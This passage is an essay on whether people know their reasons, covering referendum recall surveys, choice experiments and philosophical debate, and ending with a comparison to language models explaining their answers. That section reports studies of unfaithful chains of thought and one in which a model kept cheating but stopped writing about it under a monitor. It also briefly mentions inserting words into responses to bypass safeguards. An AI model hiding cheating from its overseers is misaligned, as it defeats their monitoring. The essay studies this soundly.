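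The steep drop in recall might also have happened before the first survey. Participants in *The Responsive Voter* did most of their forgetting about fictitious candidates within a week, and the first Irish survey went out five days after the vote. Many of the Irish voters had probably formed their views long before that, since 75% said in an exit poll that they had always known how they would vote. By the time of the referendum, someone who had opposed the amendment for twenty years may have long since forgotten what first convinced her.

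Murphy and colleagues also checked whether recent events changed the reasons people gave. Pope Francis visited Ireland two days before the three-month survey, and abortion services opened between the surveys at six and twelve months. Neither event clearly changed people's reasons. For example, 7% of Yes voters mentioned making a statement against the church in the first survey, 9% just after the Pope's visit, and 7% at six months. These results don't support the idea that people fill gaps in their memory with whatever is in the news. There were too few No voters to conclude much from their figures, since 3% of 59 people is two people.

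People who followed more news about the referendum, discussed it more or felt more affected by it were no more consistent than others. Murphy and colleagues report in their text that older people made more changes and people with larger vocabularies made fewer, but the figures in their table show the opposite. Everything they measured explained only about 3% of the variation between people. For both reasons, neither finding is a reliable way to decide whose reasons to trust.

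### Ticking reasons on a list

At the end of the last survey, Murphy and colleagues showed everyone the 30 categories in random order and asked them to tick all that applied. People should then tick even the reasons that had not come to mind or that they had not bothered to type, so if someone did not tick a reason they had once given, that would suggest real forgetting.

People gave 1,147 reasons in the first survey, and a year later they left 196 of these (17%) unticked. Their written answers left out a much larger share. People gave about 1.9 reasons each on average in the first survey and dropped 0.92 of these, nearly half, by the second. So people seem to recognise many of the reasons that they do not write down.

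But the voters ticked so many reasons that ticking one is weak evidence of remembering it. Yes voters ticked an average of 7.7 reasons, moments after writing down an average of 1.7. Only 8% of them had just mentioned compassion, but 90% ticked it. Among No voters, 60% ticked the violence or cruelty of abortion, which none of them had mentioned in the first three surveys.

The table below compares how often people who had originally given a reason ticked it with how often Yes voters in general did. The last column, calculated from the published figures, estimates how often Yes voters ticked a reason they had not given in the first survey.

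| Reason | People who first gave it | Ticked by these people | Ticked by all Yes voters | Ticked by Yes voters who had not first given it (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion for women | 98 | 96% | 90% | 89% |
| Bodily autonomy | 400 | 90% | 87% | 79% |
| Mother's life or health | 141 | 80% | 75% | 73% |
| A friend's experience | 37 | 78% | 36% | 33% |
| Personal experience | 34 | 85% | 21% | 17% |
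| A statement against the church | 36 | 36% | 14% | 12% |

The figures for people who first gave a reason include both Yes and No voters, but this makes little difference because almost all of them voted Yes. For instance, 18% of the 542 Yes voters mentioned compassion in the first survey, which accounts for all 98 people in the table who gave that reason.

Nearly everyone ticked compassion, whether or not they had mentioned it, so their ticks are very weak evidence of what they remembered. The same is largely true of the mother's health, and to a lesser extent of bodily autonomy.

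People ticked 83% of the reasons they had first given. By a rough calculation, they would have ticked about 70% if they had ticked each reason at the same rate as other people on their side. So most of the apparent recognition could come from agreeing with popular arguments.

The gaps are much wider for personal experience and friends' experiences, but they don't clearly measure memory for reasons either. A woman who once had a miscarriage can tick "personal experience" a year after the vote because the category applies to her, even if she doesn't remember thinking about the miscarriage when she voted. Someone with no such experience will leave the box empty, so a gap would appear even if everyone had forgotten their reasons. The gap for the church could similarly arise because people who disliked the church in May 2018 still disliked it a year later.

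The wording of the question makes this more likely. The written questions asked in the past tense what people's reasons had been, but the list showed other participants' reasons for their votes and asked people to tick those that "apply to you". Someone could easily take that to mean the arguments they agree with now.

Murphy and colleagues leave open whether the extra reasons people ticked were ones they had held all along or ones that merely seemed plausible when they saw them. Of the 261 people who ticked that the issue did not belong in the constitution, 195 had not mentioned this reason in any of the four surveys. Some of them may have considered it too minor to write down.

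The unticked reasons are hard to interpret too. One 20-year-old first wrote that the amendment was a sign of "the church's power over the state" and mentioned wanting a more secular Ireland. A year later, the voter did not tick "Making an anti-church statement". Murphy and colleagues count this as a forgotten reason, but a person can want a secular state without wanting to make a statement against a church. The researchers accept that their labels may not always have matched people's own descriptions, though they think this explains only a minority of cases.

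The other example is more convincing. A 54-year-old had given "To give women a choice" as the main reason for voting Yes, yet ticked five other reasons and left out bodily autonomy. That item's label included the word "choice", so its meaning was very clear. Even so, the voter may have overlooked it in a list of thirty.

Among reasons that at least ten people had given, respondents most often failed to tick the statement against the church (64% of those who had given it) and objections to the opposing campaign (53%). These were the two most hostile reasons in that group. After a landslide victory, Yes voters may have felt less angry, or less willing to say that anger had played a part. They could then have left those boxes empty while still remembering how they felt in May.

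The effect of the list also matters for Eminem's case. The share of Yes voters who wrote down a given reason changed by at most about ten percentage points over a year, but switching from an open question to a list raised the share who gave compassion from 8% to 90% within minutes. If the lawyers' survey had offered "I liked 'Kill You'" as one of several boxes to tick, far more than 1% of buyers might have ticked it. Loussier would have had better evidence for objecting to the form of the question than for objecting to the delay.

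### How much the first answer is worth

Murphy and colleagues stress that they measured consistency, not accuracy, because nobody had independently checked the first answers. The first answers in the album study were also unchecked, and Kaasa and colleagues did not know exactly how long each student had owned the album before the first interview.

The first Irish survey also had the disadvantage of coming after the result. People who know how a vote ended tend to misremember what they expected beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A Yes voter who heard on the radio that women's right to choose had won the referendum might have given that as her own reason a few days later. A survey on the day before the vote would have avoided this. The researchers had surveyed many of the same people a week before the vote, but for a study of fake news.

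The sample was also unusual. People volunteered through university emails, social media and a news website, and the analysis included only 601 of the original 1,630. Those who stayed for a year may have cared more about the referendum or been more conscientious than those who left. Ninety per cent of them supported Yes, compared with 66% nationally. The study therefore gives a fair idea of how much answers can change among interested volunteers, but not among voters in general.

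Repeated questioning could have made people more consistent, because typing out a reason helps people remember it. To measure this, the researchers would have needed a second group that gave reasons after a week and was not asked again until a year later. If that group's answers changed much more, the repeated surveys would partly explain the flat trend.

Occasionally someone explains a decision by citing an event that happened after it. Murphy and colleagues cite a man who told *The Irish Times* that he had voted for Brexit because a terrorist attack at a concert in Manchester had made him worry about immigration. The attack happened almost a year after the referendum. He may already have been worried about immigration when he voted, and so been right about his reason but wrong about what had prompted the worry. Or he may have been explaining why he still supported Brexit, much as Ines may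 give the reason she stays in her flat when her colleague asks why she took it.

People can also be wrong about when they decided. Plumb (1986) followed American voters through the 1980 presidential election, and only 40% later recalled correctly when they had chosen their candidate. Among those who said they had known all along, 13% had named the same candidate in every earlier survey. A voter who wrongly thinks she decided in January may leave out the October debate that changed her mind, because she believes it came too late to matter.

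### Founders and chief executives

*Money, money, money* (Cassar, 2007) compared how new entrepreneurs rated their reasons for starting a business with how they recalled those reasons later. Looking back, they rated both financial success and self-realization as significantly less important than they had at the time.

This is stronger evidence of biased memory than the Irish surveys provide. A rating shows how important someone considers a reason, so a lower rating cannot come from forgetting to type it. Random variation in people's answers is also a poor explanation, because the average moved in one direction. Founders who had not made much money might prefer to think they never cared much about it. They might equally have come to care less about money and assumed they had always felt that way. Comparing founders whose businesses thrived with those whose businesses struggled would help separate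 these two explanations, because the successful founders have no disappointment to justify.

Executives can misremember even what their firm's strategy was. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to report their firm's current strategy and, two years later, to recall what it had been at the time of the first report. In 58% of cases, the later account disagreed with the earlier one, which Golden had validated. He thought the executives might have forgotten or wanted to present the past in a better light. The study tested memory for the strategy rather than the reasons behind it, but an executive who misremembers the strategy may then give reasons for one the firm never had.

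Miller, Cardinal and Glick disputed in 1997 how far this result generalises, and argued that Golden's findings had led many researchers to avoid retrospective accounts altogether. Golden (1997) replied in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research* that researchers were still using such accounts, though perhaps with more precautions, and that his critics had not fully represented his work. The 58% is therefore best taken as a warning about questions like his, not as a general error rate for managers. A chief executive asked to describe a strategy has to summarise many decisions, and she might answer much more accurately if asked why she closed a particular factory.

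### Reasons that change before the decision

Choosing a college takes months, so researchers can question students while they are still deciding. Galotti (1995), in *A longitudinal study of real‐life decision making*, asked 322 American high-school students to list the colleges they were considering and the criteria they were using. The students used eight to ten criteria at a time. Six months later, they used about as many, but only about half were the same.

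People's reasons can change while they are making a decision, so a later answer can differ from an earlier one without any forgetting. A student may begin by looking for a college with a good biology department, visit several, and find that they all have one. Cost then becomes more important, and she stops thinking about biology. If she later says that she chose her college for its cost, she will be correct, even though she gave the researchers a different reason at the start. To test memory for the reasons behind a long decision, researchers therefore need to record those reasons as close as possible to the final choice.

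Galotti also showed the students 34 standard criteria at each session, and they added some of these to their own lists in later sessions. The standard criteria may therefore have suggested considerations that the students then used in their decisions. Any study that questions people before they have decided carries this risk. The Irish voters had already voted, so a list could only change what they said about their vote.

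In another 1995 paper, Galotti found that students' current views of what they should have considered when choosing a college influenced which criteria they remembered using. According to Murphy and colleagues, this supports the view that people rebuild their reasons. For example, a student who has come to think that teaching matters more than sport may remember having chosen her college for its teaching. In *Biased memory for prior decision making*, Pieters, Baumgartner and Bagozzi (2006) also used a longitudinal field study to argue that people's memory of how they made a decision is biased.

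Students' memories of their reasons may also affect how they feel about the college they chose. In *The influence of decision aids on high school students' satisfaction*, Kmett et al. (1999) had some students choose a college using a list of pros and cons or a computer program, and others choose without either aid. After one term, the researchers asked the students how satisfied they were. Among those who remembered the basis of their choice less accurately, students who had used either aid were more satisfied than those who had not. The researchers suggest that an aid increases satisfaction if it helps people identify the right reasons for their choice. If so, a student can benefit from weighing her options carefully even if she later forgets why she chose as she did.

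Ines may have started looking for a flat because she was tired of a long commute. For weeks she looked only near her office, so by the time she signed, the four flats she was choosing between were all close enough and differed only in rent. If she tells her colleague that she took the flat because it was close to work, she may be correctly remembering why she started looking. Her answer would agree with a message from the first week of her search but contradict the one she sent her sister after signing.

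## Philosophical disputes over what a wrong explanation shows

Philosophers disagree about what follows when an experiment casts doubt on the reason a person gives. Sceptics often rely on an argument like the one below, which uses the example of the shopper who chose between identical pairs of stockings.

1. The shopper says that she chose her pair because it was softer.
2. The experiment shows that a pair's position on the table affected what people chose.
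3. So her real reason was the position of the pair, not its softness.
4. She denies that position mattered, so she does not know her real reason.
5. People explain their other choices in the same way, so in general they do not know their reasons.

Timothy Wilson came close to this conclusion in 2002, when he wrote that people's explanations of their own responses are as much conjecture as their explanations of other people's. But the first two statements can both be true of the same shopper. A sceptic needs further assumptions about what a reason is and how people know their own reasons to get from those statements to the conclusion.

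### Her reason and the reason why

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, denies that the stockings' position was the shopper's real reason. He defines a person's reason as a consideration she acted on, and hardly anyone thinks stockings are better for being on the right. Position may instead explain why one pair seemed softer to her. If she then chose that pair for its softness, she is right about her reason, like Bortolotti's Sylvia. Sandis illustrates the distinction with a cow that has BSE, or mad cow disease. BSE can be the reason for the cow's death, but it makes no sense to call it the cow's reason for dying.

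In another of Sandis's examples, Frank hires Arno instead of Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank believes otherwise only because of a gender bias he is unaware of. According to Sandis, Frank knows his reason but not why he came to have it. This seems right, but Maureen wants to know whether she would have got the job if she were a man, and Frank can't tell her that by reporting his reason correctly.

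The reply also depends on what the shopper believed before she chose. Sandis says the evidence confirms that position and packaging work by changing people's beliefs about the product. The stockings study does not show this, because the interviewer asked about quality and reasons only after people had examined the stockings, when they could already have been drawn to one pair.

The shopper's explanation fails if she did not even have an impression of softness when she chose. Some explanations in earlier experiments clearly fail this way. For example, one participant chose a blonde woman and then cited dark hair as the reason.

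An explanation can also be wrong when the belief about the product is true. Bortolotti imagines Freya, who picks a nightgown because it is on the right and then says she chose it because it is softer. The nightgown is softer, but its softness played no part in her choice.

Sandis suggests that people who explain a swapped choice may have had no reason for their original choice, and simply assume that they must have had one. If so, they would still be wrong about why they acted, even though they had not mistaken one reason for another.

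He also argues that such mistakes cannot be failures of introspection, because the considerations people act on are not in their minds. The low rent is indeed a fact about Ines's flat, but she may or may not know that she acted on it, which is a fact about her.

### Judgments that outlast their reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt tried to show that people can hold a firm moral judgment for no reason. He and his colleagues told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said it was wrong and mentioned the dangers of inbreeding or damage to the relationship. When an interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, many said something like "I just know it's wrong."

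Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding". He thinks that a flash of disgust produces the judgment and that people look for reasons only afterwards. Only 31 students took part in the original study. The share who considered the siblings' behaviour acceptable rose from 20% to 32% during the interview, so about two-thirds still did not accept it.

A student who says "I can't explain it" is not confabulating, because she admits that she has run out of reasons. If Haidt is right, she was confabulating earlier, when she said the act was wrong because of inbreeding.

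Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that most students have reasons and don't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable parts of it were. The claim that sex would not harm the siblings' relationship averaged 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them averaged 20.

The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, the average number of reasons these students gave fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen of them said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still expected bad consequences. Most of those asked about the inconsistency said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume there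 was no harm.

In a third study, with 53 students, the researchers looked for people who really had no reason to object. Fourteen believed both that the siblings had come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for pleasure is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of them had nonetheless called the act wrong. When interviewed, one changed her judgment, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third said he had only been describing what society thinks. The fourth was dumbfounded in Haidt's sense.

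The interviews are good evidence that Haidt's procedure makes people look more dumbfounded than they are, but weaker evidence that people judge on the basis of their reasons, because a student, like Freya, can have a good reason and not have acted on it. In the third study, the students judged the siblings four weeks before the researchers asked whether they believed the story, so some may have come to expect harm because they already disapproved. Royzman and colleagues accept that this can happen.

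Some later evidence also supports Haidt. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* cite a report by Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund that people were dumbfounded more often when they had to do another mental task at the same time, although their judgments stayed the same. This suggests that people need less mental effort to reach such a judgment than to defend it. It does not show that they reached it without reasons, because a distracted person may have a reason but struggle to put it into words.

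### Interpreting one's own thoughts

Haidt's students were at least sure what they thought. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...*, argues that people know even this only by interpreting evidence. On his view, Ines works out what she thinks using the same ability she uses to work out what her sister thinks. She has extra evidence in her own case, such as the words and images that go through her mind. When she hears herself think "eighty pounds less", she takes this to mean that the rent has persuaded her. She interprets so quickly that she doesn't notice, and she seems to know her mind directly.

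In the discussion of his essay, Carruthers (2011) said that the claim applies only to attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, but covers almost all knowledge of them. If true, the claim would support the sceptic's fifth step, because people would use the same method whether they explained their reasons correctly or incorrectly.

Carruthers's main example comes from essay-writing experiments like Bem and McConnell's. Students who oppose higher tuition fees write in favour of them, and the researchers lead some of them to feel that they have chosen to do so. These students feel bad, and then report less opposition to higher fees. But if the researchers first ask how important the issue is, the students call it unimportant and go on opposing higher fees as much as before. Carruthers infers that they had not changed their minds about fees before they answered. In his view, they gave whichever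 answer made them feel better, then believed what they heard themselves say. If they had known their real opinion directly, they would have known that they were lying, which should have made them feel worse.

The philosopher Georges Rey objects that a person can have an ability and sometimes fail to use it. People shown playing cards very briefly can miss that one of the hearts is black, but nobody concludes that they can't see colours. Students who want to feel better might likewise ignore what they know about their own opinions.

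Carruthers wants anyone who thinks people sometimes know their thoughts directly and sometimes only interpret themselves to explain when each happens. Rey replies that nobody needs a general account of when people pay attention. That is fair, but without one he can attribute any mistake to inattention, so it is hard to see what could count against his view.

Rey's other objection is harder to answer. He imagines lying awake with an advertising jingle in his head, images of Paris, and a sudden memory of a minor encounter with a neighbour. He would be quite confident that he resented the neighbour and was looking forward to Paris, although these sounds and images seem to give him too little evidence to infer either feeling. But he admits he knows of no study of how often people are right in such cases.

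Another philosopher, Fernandez, says that people may still know their own thoughts better than other people's. Carruthers calls this an open question, but doubts that a small advantage would amount to special authority. If people were right about themselves 80% of the time and about others 75% of the time, he would not say they had authority in the usual philosophical sense, in which other people cannot normally overrule what someone says about her own mind.

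Morris and colleagues have since found that people are clearly better than observers at reporting what mattered in their own choices. This does not refute Carruthers, because the choosers could also draw on their own inner speech.

If he is right, Ines is in much the same position on the day she signs as a year later. She interprets the evidence both times, but after a year she has forgotten much of it.

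### Knowing by deciding

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. In 2001, Richard Moran developed a related view that people can know their own minds by making them up. Sandis draws on Moran and says that people know their reasons because it is up to them to weigh the considerations and settle the matter.

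Suppose someone asks Ines at the viewing why she is taking the flat. She can look at the rent, decide that it is low enough, and take the flat for that reason, without searching her mind for signs of a preference. Carruthers partly agrees. He accepts that a person asked whether she believes there are clowns on Jupiter thinks about Jupiter, not about herself, but he holds that she learns what she believes only when she hears her own answer, aloud or in her head.

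A year after Ines chose the flat, her colleague asks her why. If she answers by weighing the flat's merits again, she will probably give the walk as her reason, now that the rent has risen. This tells her why she would choose the flat today, but not why she chose it then.

Anscombe illustrates the difference with a man who goes round the shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket does not match his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if it does not match the detective's notes, the mistake is in the notes. On the day she signs, Ines is like the man, because she is deciding what to act on. A year later, she is like the detective, because her account has to match what already happened.

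Anscombe's and Moran's defenders can say that Ines still has the knowledge she gained by deciding, if she remembers it. She can recall her reason without working it out again, just as she can recall her sister's name. That is plausible, but it makes her authority about the past depend on her memory. If Harman is right that people rarely keep track of why they believe things, and the same is true of why they act, they will often be unable to remember their reasons. Sandis himself accepts that people may misremember or forget their reasons, and that they can deceive themselves about them soon after acting.

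Explaining a decision that is still in progress can affect the decision itself. A student halfway through a medical degree can say what she is studying for, and saying so may partly settle whether she continues. But if someone asks why she applied, she has to remember.

### The uses of a false account

Bortolotti accepts that confabulation has drawbacks, since people who confabulate often form further ungrounded beliefs. Roberto, for example, comes to believe that his stockings are the brightest. If Ines wrongly concludes that she chose her flat for the short walk, she may pay too much for one next time.

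Bortolotti thinks that confabulation also has benefits. People who can give a reason see themselves as competent and consistent, which may help them persist with their goals. Others can also question the reason they give, so they may end up with a better one. She cites a study of graduates looking for work, in which those who played down how much their preferences had changed felt better about their prospects and were more likely to get desirable offers.

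One objection is that people could get the same benefits by saying "I don't know." Bortolotti agrees that this can start a discussion just as well, or better, if it means there is an answer to look for. But if listeners take it to mean that the choice was random, they may drop the subject, and the speaker will not feel in charge of what she does.

Her evidence for the benefits is mostly indirect. The graduates were not inventing reasons for a choice whose cause the researchers knew. People with good prospects may also find it easier to feel consistent. And a person can see herself as competent while admitting that she has forgotten why she did something.

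In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that people can learn from reasons they did not have. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms rather than reasoning. In his example, an infant crawls to an edge and pulls back by instinct. The infant had no belief that heights are dangerous, but may form one by treating the movement as if it had been a reasoned choice. This explanation of the movement is wrong, but the belief about heights is true and useful later.

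Ines might have hurried out of the second flat because its dark stairwell made her uneasy, without thinking about why she was leaving. If she later decides that she left because she wants a safe entrance, she will have invented a reason, but she will also have learned what to look for next time.

The main difficulty is that people also rationalize actions they can learn nothing from. Cushman admits that rationalizing would make matters worse if the action were simply a mistake. Someone who wants biscuits from the kitchen and absent-mindedly walks into the living room should not conclude that the biscuits are there. He also describes an experiment in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Their liking for the place they thought they had chosen increased, although they had made no choice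 to learn from.

Cushman answers that rationalizing is beneficial on average, because instincts and habits are usually useful. Whether this is true depends on how often people act from useful habits rather than from influences like the order of stockings on a table.

Neither Bortolotti nor Cushman claims that these accounts are true of the past. If Cushman is right, the accounts also create a problem for memory. Suppose Ines forms her belief about safe entrances an hour after leaving the second flat. A year later she may remember the belief accurately but wrongly give it as her reason for leaving.

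### Which disagreements a study could settle

Several of these disputes are at least partly about facts, and researchers could test them.

| Question | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Does position make stockings seem better, or can it move people without doing so? | Tell a random half of shoppers that the pairs are identical, and see whether they still favour the one on the right |
| Do people know their reasons only by interpreting their inner speech and similar evidence? | Let observers hear choosers think aloud, and see whether they then explain the choices as well as the choosers do |
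| Do people condemn Julie and Mark because they expect harm? | Change how much harm people expect before they judge, and see whether their judgments change |
| Does inventing a reason help people more than admitting ignorance? | Encourage a random half to say "I don't know" when unsure, and compare how they make later decisions |

The results might not end the argument. If choosers still did better than observers who had heard them think aloud, Carruthers could say the choosers were also interpreting images and feelings they had not put into words.

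Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Suppose Ines thought only about the low rent and based her decision to take the flat on it, but the afternoon was so sunny that she would have signed at a higher rent too. A sceptic can say that the low rent made no difference, so it was not her real reason. A philosopher who thinks that people settle their reasons by deciding can say that it was her reason, because she based her decision on it. They agree about what happened and what would have happened if the rent had been higher, so they cannot find out by experiment who is right.

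Sandis suggests testing whether something was a person's reason by asking what she would have done without it. This works well in simple cases. But if the low rent and the short walk were each enough to persuade Ines to sign the lease, she would still have signed if one of them had been missing. By this test neither was her reason, although she may well have acted on both.

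## The comparison with language models that explain their own answers

Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of text will continue. Suppose Ines had given a chatbot the details of her four flats and asked which she should take. It recommends the fourth, she asks why, and it answers, "It is close to your office." This answer is as fluent as the one she gives her colleague a year later and, like hers, doesn't show whether the short walk made any difference to the choice.

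Researchers who study such answers often cite the experiments on people, but they draw different conclusions from them.

### Three conclusions from the human evidence

Some take the experiments as a reason to distrust language models' explanations of their own answers. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, starts from brain-damaged patients who confabulate and from Nisbett and Wilson's claim that healthy people do it too. He suggests that language models do something similar, because they produce probable text, and a probable explanation may be false.

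He supports this with an experiment in which a language model proposed changes in two technical tasks and explained how each change would help. In the first task, it tried to make programs run faster but could see little of what went on inside the processor. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. In the second, it adjusted the training of a neural network and could see directly how the training was going. 90% of its explanations matched the measurements, but only 60% of its changes helped.

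But these explanations were about computers, not the model. Suppose an engineer changes a setting because she thinks it will reduce memory delays, and the program speeds up for some other reason. She is wrong about the program but, like Bortolotti's Sylvia, right about why she changed the setting. Chacón Sartori's figures therefore don't show how often a model is right about why it made its own choices.

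Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also argue for distrust, in their case of a tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026 to put a model's internal states into words. They retell the claw and shovel test, in which P.S. explained a choice whose cause had never reached his speaking hemisphere. The tool uses two copies of the model. One describes a snapshot of an internal state in English. The other tries to rebuild the snapshot from that description, and training pushes both towards a close match.

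Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a model's state without explaining what the state does. They imagine a description that links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The link to those words may be enough to reconstruct the state, so the reconstruction might be just as close if the description added instead that the model was guessing the reader's social class.

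This is a good objection to relying on the tool alone, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to check its descriptions by other means. The parallel with P.S. is weaker, because his speaking hemisphere lacked the crucial information, whereas the copy that writes the description receives the state itself. The copy is more like a stranger who can overhear Ines thinking "eighty pounds less" but can't tell whether that thought determined her decision.

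A second conclusion is that confabulation is not unique to machines. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, describes people's stories about themselves as "partial, reconstructive, often confabulatory". She uses this in an argument about consciousness, not to excuse language models. On some theories, consciousness depends partly on an inner story that tracks the brain's workings imperfectly. If those theories are right, she argues, training a model to report its workings faithfully removes a feature that contributes to consciousness. She adds that none of this suggests compromising safety.

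The comparison does not show that a model's explanations deserve as much trust as a person's. People and models can both give unreliable explanations and still differ greatly in how often they are wrong and what they are wrong about.

The third conclusion is that people are sometimes accurate about themselves, so the accuracy of machines' accounts of themselves should be tested. Šekrst and Geld come close to this conclusion when they write that the failure of some human reports does not make all reports equally unreliable. They cite a 2021 choice blindness study by Rebouillat and colleagues that used a brain-computer interface. People's reports drew on both evidence from the decision itself and the feedback they received, and false feedback misled them more when the evidence was weak. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) similarly writes that models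 make up some accounts of themselves but may still introspect at other times.

This third position depends least on the human evidence, because it does not require a model to resemble either P.S. or someone who reports her reasons well.

### What a model has in place of memory

When Ines asks the chatbot why it picked the fourth flat, the model works from the whole conversation so far: the listings, her first question, its recommendation and her new question. Engineers call this text the context window. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that a conversation changes a person's brain but not the model's network. The context window therefore has to serve as the model's memory. Another model could receive the same text and continue as if it had made the recommendation itself.

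The model can also use more than the text. As it processes each word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations in each layer of the network, and later steps can use the stored activations for earlier words. If the low rent produced activations that tipped the recommendation, they are still available when Ines asks why, even though the recommendation never mentioned rent. The model's answer may or may not depend on them.

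If Ines starts a new conversation the next day, the model normally has neither the text nor the states from the old one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the code around a model that assembles its prompts and manages what carries over. A harness could put a note about yesterday's recommendation into today's conversation. The model would then be in the same position as Ines when she reads her old message to her sister.

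A model's explanations can also come from its training. Comșa and Shanahan note, as does Lindsey, that the text models learn from includes many people's accounts of their own thinking. A model can therefore produce "close to your office" simply because that is a common reason for taking a flat. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves in much the same way, using beliefs they have picked up from their culture.

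The biggest difference from human memory is that, within a conversation, the model's record of the words stays exact and its stored states don't fade. If Ines pasted an exact copy of the conversation into the same model a year later, it should compute much the same states again, because they depend only on the network and the text. But rereading the listings would not put Ines back in the frame of mind she was in when she signed.

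A language model has no close equivalent of Ines knowing her reason on the day and gradually losing it over a year. The model loses everything at once when a conversation ends. If it gives a wrong reason during the conversation, a step other than retention has failed. The state that tipped the recommendation may never have been available to report, or the question may not have led the model to use it.

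### Reasons written before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues put biasing hints into prompts, much as an experimenter might plant an influence on a person's choice. The models followed the hints, but their written reasoning did not mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with six kinds of hint on newer models built for reasoning, which also often left out a hint they had used.

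If a model's explanation leaves out a hint, that does not prove the rest of its reasoning is false. The hint might lead the model to weigh the evidence differently, just as position might have changed how people judged the stockings, and the steps it writes might then lead to its answer. To find out, researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' chains of thought short or added mistakes to them, and the answers often stayed the same. According to Šekrst, later results are more mixed. Tutek and colleagues (2025) removed the information in particular steps from the network itself and found that only some of the steps affected the answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues (2026) found that the written reasoning influenced answers mainly in short stretches. It had more influence on problems that needed more computation, and in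 models specially trained to reason.

Some researchers check a model's explanation against what happens inside the network. In 2025, Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas before the answer "Austin" appeared. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". If the model had explained that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, it would have accurately described how it reached its answer. In other cases, they found that the model made up reasoning to support an answer it had already been given.

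A chain of thought is closer to Ines thinking aloud at the viewing than to her answering a colleague a year later, but even that comparison has limits. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2011 review of 94 studies in which Fox and colleagues found that thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on how accurately people did a task. Models, however, get more questions right when they write out their steps. Writing the steps can therefore be part of how a model reaches its answer, which is why cutting them short is a sensible test.

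A model's chain of thought may also look honest only because training rewarded it for looking that way, a risk that people who think aloud in a laboratory hardly face. Baker and colleagues trained a model while a second model checked its chain of thought for signs of cheating. Under strong pressure to keep its reasoning free of those signs, the first model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it.

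### A word the model did not choose

To test whether models can report their internal states, Lindsey planted states whose content he knew. For each of 50 words, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about [word]", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern representing that word. He told the model that he might insert such patterns into its network, inserted one, and asked whether it detected anything.

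At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the inserted pattern and named the right concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never reported a pattern. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the insertion before using the word for the concept, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own output. The inserted patterns also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

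In one odd failure, Lindsey inserted the pattern for "ocean", and the model answered that it detected nothing, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The pattern had affected the model's wording without the model reporting it, much as the word pairs affected the students who said "Tide".

The result also depended on the question. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the inserted concept. The 20% is therefore not a general rate at which the model can report its states. Lindsey had also searched for the layer and strength that worked best, and nothing like this insertion happens when Ines uses a chatbot.

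Another of his experiments is closer to the card trick. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model typically answered that it was an accident.

Most people in the card trick failed to report the swap, but that result is not comparable with Lindsey's. The researchers had matched the faces for attractiveness, whereas the words inserted in Lindsey's experiment were unrelated to the sentence. The experimenter in the card trick asked people why they had chosen the face, while Lindsey's question openly raised the possibility of a mistake. Anthropic also trains its models to resist words that users insert into their responses, because people use such insertions to get around a model's safeguards.

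Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations for the sentence, which came before the inserted answer. The model then accepted "bread" as its intended answer more often. He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect depended on adding the pattern for the right word, and it did not appear when he added the pattern after the answer.

The text of the conversation was the same each time, so someone who read only the text would have had no basis for answering differently. The model's reply must therefore have depended on its stored states. This is stronger evidence than a fluent explanation. No comparable experiment has added an intention to a person's memory while leaving everything else unchanged.

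It is less clear that the model was looking up a stored intention. The pattern may have changed the sentence's associations, so that "bread" seemed a natural response to it. The model could then have assessed whether the word fitted without any record of having planned it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but this doesn't rule out a change in the sentence's associations. He accepts that there are possibilities between working out the likely answer afresh and looking up an earlier intention.

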